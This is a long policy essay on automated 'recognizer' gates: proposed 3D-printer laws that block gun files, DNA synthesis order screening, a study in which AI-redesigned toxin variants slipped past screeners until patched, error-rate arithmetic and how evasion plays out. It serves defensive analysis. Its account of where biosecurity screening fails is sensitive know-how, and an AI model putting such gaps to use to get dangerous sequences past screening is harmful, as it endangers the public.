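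The EFF's strongest argument, which concerns the second task, is that firearms don't share one highly specific design as paper currency does, and their few simple mechanical functions can take an unlimited number of forms. Everytown's best reply is that a gate does not need to handle all of them. Many of its examples involve teenagers, including one in San Jose whose bedroom held 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. A teenager who downloads a popular design is like the young hobbyist counterfeiter, and a recognizer limited to known files might stop a good number of such people, though it would do much less to stop a skilled designer. The law's wording should reflect that limit, but "capable of ensuring" suggests a good deal more.

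Neither side gave the legislature measurements to support its case. Everytown's statement, as the Judiciary Committee printed it, includes no error rates for the technology it mentions, and the coalition predicted false alarms in its statement without estimating how often they would occur. Public Safety Committee staff found no existing performance standards for such algorithms and expected some misses and false alarms under any standard. The final act makes testing a little easier because it protects people from a California civil-liability law when they share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

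In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) makes a more general objection. He accepts the policy's aims but expects it to fail because, like digital rights management (the locks that publishers put on films and electronic books), it tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. The banknote system is a partial counterexample, though its effect is unknown and its designers could mark the banknotes themselves. Schneier's objection therefore applies more strongly to guns than to money.

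### Is the problem large enough?

Everytown's case also depends on printed guns being a growing danger. AB 2047's author cited the group's finding that recoveries of printed guns rose 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024. The two committee analyses repeat the percentage without giving the number of guns, so the increase might be from dozens or from thousands. Fortune reported that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made crime guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal report did not specify how many were printed rather than assembled from kits or made with milled parts.

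In California, recoveries of ghost guns rose from three in 2013 to nearly 11,000 in 2021, then fell by 23 percent by 2023. Over part of that period, the state and federal governments tightened the rules on parts and kits. The decline could mean that ordinary legal restrictions work and that a printer gate would add little. It could equally be that printed guns increased while kit guns fell by a larger number. To learn whether blocking technology helped, a state would need police to record how each gun was made, starting well before the sales ban.

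The EFF stresses in its posts that people rarely use 3D printers to make guns or gun parts. One post from April 2026 lists repairs, decorations, prototypes and small-batch manufacturing as the usual work. This is a good argument that the gate would be a burden, since it would examine an enormous number of harmless jobs. It is a weaker argument that the gate would have little benefit, because one printed gun can kill someone.

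### Privacy, competition and rights

Every print job has to go through the check, so the check could reveal what people make. The coalition that opposed AB 2047 feared that remote checking would expose medical devices and protest equipment to the printer's vendor. The EFF added that a database built for guns could later expand to copyright or political speech. The California Police Chiefs Association replied that the bill would not affect lawful uses of printers, which does not really address surveillance. A better reply is that neither law requires a remote server or lets the state collect print jobs. A standard could require the check to run on the owner's computer, or forbid vendors to keep the files. But running it locally would put information from the library on private machines, and New York restricts who may see that library.

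Both sides expect the effects to spread beyond the two states. The EFF thinks manufacturers will not maintain separate software and stock for California, so the restrictions will reach buyers elsewhere. Many supporters would welcome that. In Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026), twenty prosecutors urged Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to install blocking technology voluntarily, and Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg pointed out that trafficking crosses state borders. Wide adoption would answer the gun-rights objection that criminals can buy printers out of state. It would also make an early mistake in the standard much harder to correct.

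Fabbaloo raises the opposite possibility, that some brands will leave New York because compliance is not worth the trouble. The California Rifle & Pistol Association similarly predicts higher prices and harm to small businesses. Supporters can point to the long timetables and feasibility conditions, which give companies several years to object or adapt. These provisions help less if the eventual standard suits only a company large enough to control its own printer, slicer and servers. Since the working group and ASTM will both need industry expertise, they should include people who make open-source printers as well as large manufacturers.

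Gun-rights groups also cite the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. In its 2022 *Bruen* decision, the Supreme Court required gun regulations to fit the country's historical tradition. The California Rifle & Pistol Association argued that AB 2047 raises serious concerns under that test and amounts to a ban on non-compliant printers for most consumers. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill faces little Second Amendment risk because it regulates the commercial sale of machines, and the Court has not cast doubt on conditions for the commercial sale of guns themselves.

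The analysis was less definite about free speech. Courts disagree about when computer code counts as protected expression, and a law that requires particular software might compel a manufacturer to speak. In a 2026 case about New Jersey's restrictions on gun files, a federal appeals court ruled that code is inherently functional and that a challenger must show an expressive purpose. That ruling helps the states, since a detection algorithm mostly controls whether a printer runs. But the committee's analysis described putting a limiting device on machines that can make far more than guns as "a new step", and it left the constitutional question open.

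## DNA orders: recognizing a dangerous sequence

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, and most genes are stretches of DNA that cells use as instructions for building a protein. Researchers order synthetic genes for work on vaccines, enzymes and diagnostic tests, but the same service could supply the gene for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. Many companies therefore check each order with a *screener*, software or a service that compares the order with *sequences of concern*. These are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

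Screening began as a voluntary practice. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, traces it to an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in 2009 and to guidance from the US health department in 2010. The department updated its guidance in 2023. The Federal Register notice (2023) explains that laboratories can now convert RNA to DNA and back, so a rule that covers only one makes little sense, and that benchtop synthesizers have become common.

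### From order to shipment

*Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes the "best match" method that the industry's protocol recommends. The screener compares the order with a public database of known sequences, including harmless ones, and finds the closest match. If that match comes from a harmful pathogen, the screener flags the order. The harmless sequences matter because a dangerous bacterium shares many of its genes, almost unchanged, with harmless relatives. An order for one of those genes will resemble the pathogen's version, but it may resemble the harmless relative's more.

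Different DNA sequences can also encode the same protein. Screeners therefore translate an order into the protein it would produce and compare that protein as well as the DNA, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026).

After a flag, specialists at the company judge whether the match is significant. The company also checks whether the customer's institution is legitimate, whether the person is who they claim to be, and whether the stated research purpose is plausible, then releases or refuses the order. Photoshop's banknote check has no such review. A vaccine laboratory with a good reason to order a flagged sequence can usually explain to someone why it needs it. The human review costs much more per order than the automated comparison, so companies have a reason to keep flags rare.

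In June 2025 the US standards institute NIST ordered three small rings of DNA containing fragments that laboratories use to detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The first company flagged the smallpox sequence and asked for more information about the customer. NIST then sent the same order to other companies, and its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* gives the results for twelve orders. Nine led to some kind of follow-up and three went ahead without any. NIST lists the possible reasons for those three: the company did not screen, it screened and judged the sequence safe, or it found a match but recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. The second and third are reasonable decisions, but the customer can't tell them apart from a failure to screen, because the DNA arrives in every case. An inspector who wants to know whether a company screens will therefore need to see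 its records as well as what it delivers.

Screening is a recognizer with a permissive default, because an order that matches nothing dangerous can go ahead. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond sequence similarity* that screeners are meant to confirm with high confidence that an order poses no biosecurity risk, but in practice can rule out only known sequences of concern and close variants. As worded, the printer laws also require more than a recognizer can do.

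### Agreeing on the list

Most definitions of which sequences a screener should flag start with the organism. Governments list dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a sequence is a concern if its best match belongs to something on the list.

This rule is easy to apply, but it raises false alarms over the many ordinary genes a listed bacterium needs to live and grow, and it misses any harmful sequences in unlisted organisms. In *Inter-tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues compared several screeners on the same sequences. While building the test, they found pieces of virulence factors, the components that help a pathogen cause disease, that exactly matched unregulated organisms. They warn that such a match does not mean a sequence is benign.

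Developers of different screeners have therefore defined dangerous sequences differently. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million test sequences and ran them through four screening systems, which agreed on more than 80 percent. Ordinary orders should cause much less disagreement, because the collection includes listed pathogens and toxins alongside their unlisted relatives, where disagreement is most likely.

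The group then worked with outside experts on a written rubric for deciding what a screener should flag. Applying it has so far reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 percent for controlled viruses, but by only 10.7 percent across the whole collection. A clearer definition helps most where biologists already know what each gene does. Elsewhere, some of the disputes probably reflect gaps in biological knowledge, which a clearer definition cannot fill.

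The people who maintain a list of dangerous sequences have to discover what belongs on it, whereas the central banks designed everything on theirs.

### Similarity and function

Even a perfect list of dangerous sequences would not solve the main problem. Screening measures how similar an order is to a known dangerous sequence, but the harm depends on what the resulting molecule does in a living body.

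Proteins that share an ancestor tend to have similar sequences and do similar work, so a close match to a toxin gene deserves attention. But a protein's function depends on its folded shape and the chemistry of a few important sites. A small change that affects either one can disable a toxin while leaving its sequence almost identical, and two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job.

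In this respect DNA is closer to gun parts than to banknotes. For most of the history of screening, the gap between similarity and function mattered little, because people who wanted a working protein nearly always started from a natural one. AI protein-design software can now propose working proteins whose sequences differ substantially from anything in nature. This is very useful in medicine, but it makes screening harder.

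### The test published in *Science*

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, measured how much this affects the screeners that DNA companies use. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors to the study from the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and from Battelle, RTX BBN and Aclid, which develop screening software. Others came from Microsoft, the University of Birmingham and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization based in Geneva.

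Researchers used AI to generate roughly 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but could not reliably detect the altered versions. Results varied a good deal between tools, and eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one flagged only about 23 percent of the variants.

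The group treated the finding as software companies treat a newly discovered security flaw. According to Microsoft, it kept the weakness confidential while developers prepared patches and later put the sensitive data under controlled access. The patches improved detection considerably, to a final average rate of 97 percent according to an earlier account of the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

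The 97 percent figure covers only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work like the original protein. Science News describes the remainder as about 3 percent of variants, which makes the result sound broader than it is. eWeek reports that the upgraded screeners caught an average of 72 percent, apparently of all variants. Which number a regulator should care about depends on how good the predictions are. If they are good, most of the variants that screeners still miss are broken proteins, and missing those does no harm, but if they are poor, some of the variants excluded from the 97 percent figure do work.

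Nobody could check this directly, since the group worked entirely on computers and testing the variants would have meant producing toxins. NIST, working with Microsoft and Twist, instead ran laboratory tests on redesigned versions of safe proteins. Designs predicted to have nearly the same structure as the original did not necessarily keep its function. This suggests that a count of missed designs overstates the number of dangerous designs that were missed, though nobody knows how closely results from harmless proteins apply to harmful ones.

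Outside scientists were concerned but not alarmed. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, pointed out that turning a digital sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He still wanted society to act before AI makes those later steps easier. James Diggans of Twist, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Twist can readily see what its screener flags, but it knows less about what the screener misses because customers rarely report orders that were wrongly approved.

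The study is the best public evidence on how well a recognizer detects unfamiliar versions of a known danger. Cooperation between competitors worked, and most of them fixed the shared problem before the public heard about it. But the screeners had been missing these variants for some time, and nobody noticed until a deliberate test. A standard for any recognizer should therefore include regular, funded tests of this kind. It should also account for how fast a fix can reach the machines. A DNA company can update its screener for every customer at once, whereas a benchtop synthesizer bought years ago may still be running old software.

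### A second test of the patched screeners

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (June 2026), Horvitz and colleagues reported a harder test, in which they gave four patched screeners short fragments of AI-redesigned proteins of concern. Short fragments are harder to judge because they contain less information, just as a novel is harder to identify from half a sentence than from a page. Guidance has therefore traditionally set a minimum length for screening. The US guidance asked companies to screen sequences of 200 letters or more, and to lower that minimum to 50 by 2026.

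Two of the four screeners robustly detected fragments as short as 50 letters with no further changes, which exceeds the standard in the US screening framework. The other two performed better after their developers upgraded them.

This is a good result for the existing approach, but Horvitz and colleagues still conclude that developers urgently need alternative ways to screen. The two statements are consistent because both tests measured only whether a screener could recognize known dangerous proteins after redesign. Developers can improve at that by updating their software to recognize redesigned versions. It is much less clear that this would help with a harmful protein that has no close counterpart on any list.

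### Predicting what a sequence does

Abel and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the *Science* study, propose screening for function. The screener would predict a protein's likely function from its sequence and flag any protein that could perform a harmful one, regardless of what it resembles.

There are too many working proteins to list, but they share patterns that an AI model can learn. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a short one of 75 units has 20⁷⁵ possible sequences, or roughly 4 followed by 97 zeros. Abel and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may be able to do even a simple task, such as attaching to one particular molecule, which still leaves an enormous number. They argue that working proteins are both rare and predictable because they have to satisfy strict physical and chemical requirements.

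They also narrow the screener's task from determining what a protein does to deciding whether one specific harmful function can be confidently ruled out. A small model trained for that function would rule it out, find it likely, or report too little confidence to decide. Unless the model ruled the function out, the order would go to a human reviewer.

The third answer would change the screener's default. A conventional screener clears an unfamiliar sequence, but under this proposal a sequence that the model cannot judge would wait for a person to review it. The screener would still be a recognizer, but its default would be closer to that of a certificate gate, and it would take on some of the gate's drawbacks.

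Those costs could grow quickly, because a company would need many such models to cover many harmful functions. Suppose it runs 100, and each wrongly flags one harmless order in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, nearly one harmless order in ten will be flagged at least once. Abel and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest moving later to a group of models that together build a profile of each protein. They would start with protein toxins, whose workings scientists understand comparatively well, then add certain virus proteins. They would postpone the more complicated ways microbes cause disease.

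This order of work is sensible, but it means early versions will cover only part of the danger. A toxin is one molecule with one main effect. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on how many of its parts interact with each other and with the host, so a prediction about a single protein is little help in judging this. The models would also learn mostly from natural proteins and their close relatives, because nearly all the laboratory measurements come from them. Abel and colleagues admit that nobody yet understands well where such models fail. Function-based screening is meant to catch unfamiliar designs, but its predictions have been tested least on those designs.

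For these reasons they want to add function prediction to existing screeners and keep the comparison with known sequences. Some products already do both. A developer can also use predictions to generate likely variants of a known dangerous sequence and add them to the database, so an ordinary similarity search will find them.

Even if a model identified a toxin's function perfectly, someone would still have to decide which customers have a legitimate use for it. Doctors use botulinum toxin as a medicine, and laboratories study toxins to develop treatments. The model would flag orders for these purposes too.

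Google DeepMind has tried something closer to the banknote approach with SynthID Bio, a proof of concept for placing a hidden mark in AI-generated protein sequences and structures without degrading how the proteins work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit that also works on biological risks, describes the project in *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA company could look for the mark to identify sequences from a particular AI system. The system's developer would be marking its own product, as a central bank does. But a counterfeiter has to imitate the marked original, whereas someone designing a protein can choose software that adds no mark. The mark would therefore work best as a certificate of source for responsible users, and its absence would not show whether a sequence is dangerous.

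### What the test sets can show

All these proposals depend on measuring whether a screener works, and NIST has done much of the public work on this. Its first test set contained sequences 200 letters long, labeled according to the screening guidance of the time. NIST sent the sequences without the labels to the developers of six screeners. Every screener flagged more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern (sensitivity) and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly (accuracy).

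Most of the disagreements involved a single screener, and Laird and colleagues could usually trace them to a different definition or method. In one case, a screener flagged a fragment of a virus that infects only bacteria because a 63-letter stretch resembled part of a listed human virus. The developer had already begun screening shorter stretches, as the guidance recommends for the future. The test counted the flag as an error, so this stricter screening slightly lowered the product's score.

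NIST turned this into a regular exercise in August 2025. Each month, DNA companies can get 1,000 sequences through one of three partner organizations, mark each one "flag" or "no flag", and return their answers for scoring. The set has 200 sequences that a company should flag, 200 that it should not, and 600 that do not count towards the score. NIST receives the results without the companies' names. As of July 2026, the median sensitivity was 96.75 percent, so a typical company missed six or seven of the 200 sequences it should have flagged. The median accuracy was 97.88 percent.

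To pass, a company needs sensitivity above 95 percent but accuracy only above 75 percent. If accuracy covers the 400 graded sequences, a company could wrongly flag about 90 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. NIST evidently considers misses worse than false alarms, which is reasonable when a human reviewer can correct a false alarm and nobody reviews a miss. A printer that refuses jobs without human review would need a much tighter limit on false alarms.

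A good score shows that a company's screener can recognize established sequences of concern. This is useful because some of the companies in NIST's ordering exercise may not have screened at all. But the score doesn't show how well the screener detects redesigned proteins. In the *Science* study, detection was nearly perfect for the original proteins but poor for the altered ones. The monthly test also can't show whether a company screens real orders as carefully as test sequences, and a median doesn't show how the weakest company performs, which matters because a malicious customer would hope to find that company.

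NIST is preparing a new set with sequences of 50 letters. It has also worked with other organizations to measure the activity of more than 30,000 AI-generated enzymes in one study and about 40,000 in another. The second study took just over two months from receiving the sequences to delivering the data. Unlike the monthly scores, these measurements show how often AI designs work. Both the 97 percent figure and the case for function-based screening depend on that rate.

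### One safeguard among several

A US policy of November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, responded that screening is necessary but only one of many tools, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. She worries that a focus on synthetic DNA leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open, and wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

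Her argument is strong because those measures do not depend on recognizing anything. A hospital with spare capacity is useful even against a virus that is not on any list. But the measures are also slow and expensive, and they reduce the damage from an outbreak without preventing it.

Those who favour screening mostly accept that it is incomplete but defend it as a good place to intervene. Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a choke point because AI can produce a design on any computer, but somebody still has to turn it into a molecule. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* (2026) adds that an order reveals both what someone wants and who wants it. Few other stages of biological work give a company both facts while it can still refuse. Abel and colleagues write that screening cannot address every risk but remains one of the most scalable and effective points of intervention.

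The two sides disagree mainly about how far screening can be relied on. The *Science* study found a gap that nobody had noticed, which is bad news if screening is expected to stop every determined expert. But a screener that catches most known dangers is well worth having if the goal is to stop careless customers and people of limited skill, and to make everyone else's work slower and riskier. That goal is more realistic, and it makes the steps around the software more important. Customer checks can stop an order whose sequence looks harmless, and records can help investigators trace an order that should not have gone out. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials have called for a law that would make both screening and recordkeeping mandatory.

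## Setting error rates and planning for evasion

When forbidden commands are rare, as they surely are among print jobs and DNA orders, a recognizer can catch nearly all of them and still be wrong almost every time it refuses a command. Anyone setting limits on errors therefore has to start by estimating how rare forbidden commands are.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the printers under a standard receive 1,000,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden. The recognizer catches 95 percent of the forbidden jobs and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the rest. It therefore catches 95 forbidden jobs and misses 5, but it also refuses 9,999 legitimate jobs. Only 95 of its 10,094 refusals, less than 1 percent, are correct.

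The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of jobs that are forbidden, d the share of those that the recognizer catches, and f the share of legitimate jobs that it wrongly flags, the share of refusals that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

For half of the refusals to be correct, false alarms must not outnumber catches. Here that means at most 95 false alarms among 999,900 legitimate jobs, or about 1 in 10,500. For nine in ten refusals to be correct, the false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 95,000. Catching more forbidden jobs hardly helps, because a recognizer that caught all 100 but still flagged 1 percent of legitimate jobs would also be right in less than 1 percent of its refusals.

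In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) reached the same conclusion about software that watches computer systems for intruders. At a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, a detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also drew on studies of power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. A printer's owner sees the warning, knows that the job was a shelf bracket, and may decide to remove the gate as a defect.

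A gate can be worth having even if few of its refusals are correct. In the illustration, the gate raises about 105 false alarms for each gun part it stops. If an owner can clear up a mistake in ten minutes, owners lose roughly 18 hours in total per gun part stopped, which many legislators would accept. If an appeal takes a week, or if each refusal sends a report to the police, the same error rates look much worse. Because more than 99 in 100 refusals are mistaken, nobody should treat a refusal as evidence against the owner.

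Wrongful refusals would also affect some users more than others. At a 1 percent error rate, someone who prints one ordinary object a day would be refused three or four times a year, while someone who makes toy blasters might be refused most days. An average over all jobs would not show this difference, so a standard should set separate error limits for ordinary jobs and for lawful objects that resemble forbidden ones.

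These figures depend on the guess that 100 jobs in a million are forbidden. If the true number is 10, the false-alarm rate at which half of refusals are correct drops to about 1 in 105,000. During a trial period, the gate could log what it would have refused, and reviewers could examine a sample of all jobs with their owners' consent. This would show how many false alarms to expect, but it would probably find too few forbidden jobs to estimate their number well.

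### What moving the threshold costs

Loosening the match threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, as the table below shows with invented numbers. The middle row repeats the numbers from the earlier illustration.

| Match required | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very close | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Fairly close | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
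| Loose | 99 | 1 | 29,997 | 0.3% |

Going from the first row to the second yields 15 more catches, with about 600 additional false alarms for each. The next step yields only four more, with about 5,000 additional false alarms for each. A regulator who asks for "the highest possible detection rate" is asking for the last row, probably without having seen how many false alarms it adds. It would be better for regulators to ask developers for the whole curve and decide at what point another catch no longer justifies the additional false alarms.

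Real filters show the same pattern. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, tested safeguards on AI programs that turn a photograph into a printable shape. Off-the-shelf image filters caught at most 27.3 percent of harmful inputs. Other safeguards caught more, but wrongly flagged over 30 percent of harmless objects that were each chosen because they are easy to confuse with a harmful one. A combination of safeguards let through less than 1 percent of the harmful shapes and had a false-alarm rate of 11 percent.

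A false alarm rate of 11 percent would mean about 110,000 false alarms in the million print jobs. Ordinary printing should produce fewer, because the test deliberately included difficult cases. But the rate would have to fall about a thousandfold to reach 1 in 10,500.

### Reading a test result

Developers often summarize a recognizer's performance as a single accuracy figure, which is close to useless for a gate. A gate that never refused anything would be 99.99 percent accurate on the million jobs in the illustration. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018), an early attempt to detect weapons before or during printing, reported 98.16 percent accuracy. Its error rate of 1.84 percent is more than 190 times the break-even rate in the illustration.

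Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* has since reported much better results. It tested several detectors on small parts that convert a handgun to automatic fire, including disguised copies. The best detector, which uses a mathematical description of a shape rather than AI, raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary models and missed 2 of about 4,000 forbidden ones. It took about a tenth of a second per file on a laptop. Matching digital fingerprints of files, which the project calls the industry's status quo, did no better than chance.

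These measurements are strong evidence that a printer or slicer can recognize known designs, and neither side gave California's legislature any like them. They do not yet show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test on 1,000 harmless models would still produce no false alarms more than a third of the time, and in the illustration that rate would mean about ten false alarms for every correct detection. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless models without a false alarm.

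The Columbia project's targets for real use are fewer than 1 false alarm in 10,000 and fewer than 1 miss in 1,000, and it estimates that guaranteeing them would take 10 to 100 times more data. Even if a recognizer just met both targets, about half of its refusals in the illustration would be wrong, with about 100 catches and 100 false alarms.

Testing more files would not resolve every uncertainty. The forbidden test files all derive from 28 original designs of one type of part, so a very low miss rate on them is weak evidence about other gun parts, and the project expects a design absent from its catalogue to pass. The detectors also read the complete 3D model, so a gate that receives only G-code would need its own test.

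Fortune quotes a technical account manager at Physna, which sells geometric search, as saying the technique is "mature" and ready for this problem. It may well be mature as a search tool, where a person reviews the results and ignores the poor matches, but a gate acts on its matches without human review.

### A checklist from California's June draft

The June 2026 draft of AB 2047 contained a good outline of what a recognizer standard should cover. With a few additions, the requirements in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis would suit a standard for other devices too.

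- **Limits on both kinds of error.** The draft called for acceptable rates of false alarms and misses but left the numbers to the state's Department of Justice. A standard should also say which mix of jobs a tester must use, and require the test to run at the threshold that customers will get.
- **No demand for perfection.** The department could not require a miss rate of zero, or complete success in preventing evasion. The one sure way to miss nothing is to refuse everything.
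- **Regular updates.** The detector had to be capable of receiving new forbidden files often enough to keep up with new gun designs, and the standards had to include a process for reviewing new detection methods. But a capacity to receive updates is of little use if nobody has to send them, so a standard should name who must do so and for how many years.
- **Testing against foreseeable circumvention.** The controls around the detector had to make foreseeable evasion substantially less likely, and developers had to confirm by testing that known gun files rarely got through.

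Under the draft, manufacturers would have attested to their own tests, and the attorney general could have investigated if an attestation was incomplete or looked doubtful. A developer has a reason to test against easy evasion attempts, so an independent laboratory should choose at least some of the attempts used in testing.

The enacted text on GovBuddy contains none of these details, and it permits the department to accept manufacturers' own certification. The department could restore every item on the list by regulation, but the act does not require it to.

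### The theoretical limit on perfect detection

The draft was right not to demand perfection, which is impossible for software. Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no detector can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Suppose a perfect detector existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either way the verdict is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

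This has limited consequences in practice. Evans (2017) explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof means any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, but not that it must be wrong often. Cohen pointed out that a suitable detector can find any particular virus, and suggested tolerating some errors of both kinds to catch a large number of viruses. The result also depends on the exact question. In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) posed a related question about the risk of security hazards and found that a procedure can always answer it for a large class of program behaviours.

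Cohen's proof doesn't apply to many devices. It depends on a self-contradicting program that runs the detector and acts on the answer, which a DNA sequence can't do, and neither can G-code without loops or conditions. A gate with enough time can follow a print job in such G-code to its last move and calculate the resulting shape. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) likewise limits the impossibility to large classes of systems, and systems that can't run whatever information they receive as a general program can fall outside it. Robots are harder because their commands are often full programs with loops and decisions. A standard for them could limit the commands to a simpler language, or have the gate refuse any program it can't finish analysing.

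Calculating a shape does not reveal its purpose, however. Cohen had a similar problem. His definition of a virus was exact, but it included a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which is legitimate. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The main obstacle with gun parts is also the definition, and opponents of printer gates cannot cite Cohen's theorem as proof that the gates will fail.

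### Discovery, disclosure, patch and deployment

A miss rate measured in a test will not stay the same afterward. Five misses in 100 is a fair forecast only while nobody knows which five jobs get through. Once people learn of a gap, they will send more forbidden jobs through it until somebody closes it, and then somebody else will find another. The coalition against AB 2047 called this a "cat-and-mouse game" in its statement to the Senate Public Safety Committee, and Cohen similarly described a "game" between virus writers and defenders.

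Each round of the contest between evaders and developers has four stages: discovery, disclosure, patching and deployment. Someone finds that the recognizer passes a job it should refuse, and the developer receives a report of the gap. The developer then writes and tests a patch, which is slow to reach the machines. If a researcher finds the gap, the developer may have a patch ready before the public hears of it, as the makers of DNA screening tools did in 2025. If the finder wants to exploit the gap, the developer may not learn of it until police recover a gun made that way.

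Each patch that adds a forbidden design to the library can raise the false alarm rate, because harmless objects may resemble the new design. Before each release, developers should therefore rerun the full set of harmless models as well as check that the patch works.

How quickly a round finishes depends partly on who can test the recognizer. A hostile user needs only a printer, but a researcher who wants to properly measure how often the recognizer misses prohibited files also needs such files and permission to hold them. The Columbia team kept its files private and ran everything on a laptop to avoid copying them to a shared server. It reports that there is no shared, properly governed collection that others could use to check their own detectors. Until one exists, most of the people looking for gaps in a recognizer will be those who want to exploit them.

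The speed of updates matters just as much, and a recognizer inside a printer is harder to update than one on a company's server. 3D Printing Industry notes that many printers work offline and it is unclear who would maintain the database of forbidden designs or how updates would reach them.

Some devices will never update, which can lower the catch rate across all devices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recognizer catches 95 percent of forbidden jobs on current printers and 50 percent on printers with an old library. If 30 percent of printers never update, the overall catch rate is about 82 percent, although the laboratory still reports 95 percent. The overall rate would be even lower if people with forbidden jobs were more likely than others to own old machines. California's act lets the department revise its performance standards, but the act regulates sales, so a revision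 would not require anyone to update a printer already sold.

A standard could control how quickly devices are updated by requiring a public contact for reports, a maximum number of days to produce a patch, a minimum share of connected devices that must receive it within a month, and a period of guaranteed support. It also has to specify what a device does when its library is out of date. For a hobbyist's printer, continuing to use the old library seems better, since every legitimate job it refused would be a false alarm. Refusing new orders until the update arrives is easier to justify for a benchtop synthesizer, where one missed detection could do far more damage.

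### Is it worth stopping only casual misuse?

An imperfect recognizer can still be worth having if it stops people with little skill, such as a teenager who downloads a popular gun file. Researchers make a similar argument for a method of tracing 3D-printed parts. Forensic Magazine's *Unique Fingerprints in 3D Printing may Foil Adversaries* describes a hidden mark, readable even from broken pieces, that could help investigators link a part to a printer or its owner. Netanel Raviv of Washington University in St. Louis, who led the work, accepts that the mark has limits against resourceful experts but argues that it greatly raises the skill a criminal needs to stay undetected.

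Supporters sometimes promise more than this argument justifies. In a 2025 white paper, Everytown sensibly presents detection algorithms as one part of a wider strategy that includes moderating online platforms and setting rules for schools and libraries. But in the same passage, it calls for regulation that would make it "impossible" to print a gun on a 3D printer, and no recognizer can guarantee that.

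The serious objection is that once an expert gets past a gate and shares the result as a file, casual users can download it and need no skill of their own. This happened with copy protection on films and music, and it is the strongest part of Schneier's comparison with digital rights management. The objection can be partly answered. If thousands of teenagers can find a file, the keepers of the library can find it too, and once they add it, printers can refuse it. Whether a recognizer stops casual users therefore depends largely on whether updates reach printers faster than new files reach users. If updates take a year, the objection is probably right.

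A standards body could safely test part of this claim by designing a harmless object, adding it to the forbidden library, and paying beginners and experts to try to print it on printers with the gate. If beginners mostly fail and experts mostly succeed, the gate raises the skill required. The body could then share the experts' results with a second group of beginners, under confidentiality, and measure how long the advantage lasts before and after an update. It would need to publish only the success rates.

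Showing that blocking print jobs leads to fewer guns is harder, because someone whose job is blocked may borrow another printer or buy a gun. A count of blocked jobs would therefore overstate the benefit, as would counting false alarms, which may be most of the total. Police seizures are more useful evidence. Columbia's benchmark reports that New York police seized about 100 printed guns in 2019 and more than 600 in 2022, which is enough for a large change to be visible.

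Simply comparing the years before and after a law would still mislead. Ghost-gun recoveries in California fell after 2021 without a gate, so a gate introduced that year would have seemed to cause the fall. A better study would compare states that adopt the requirement with similar states that do not. Where investigators can identify the printer, they should also record whether it had a gate and how old its library was. If gated printers made up half of those in use but produced only a tenth of the printed guns that police traced, that would be good evidence for the gate, provided the two groups of owners were otherwise alike.

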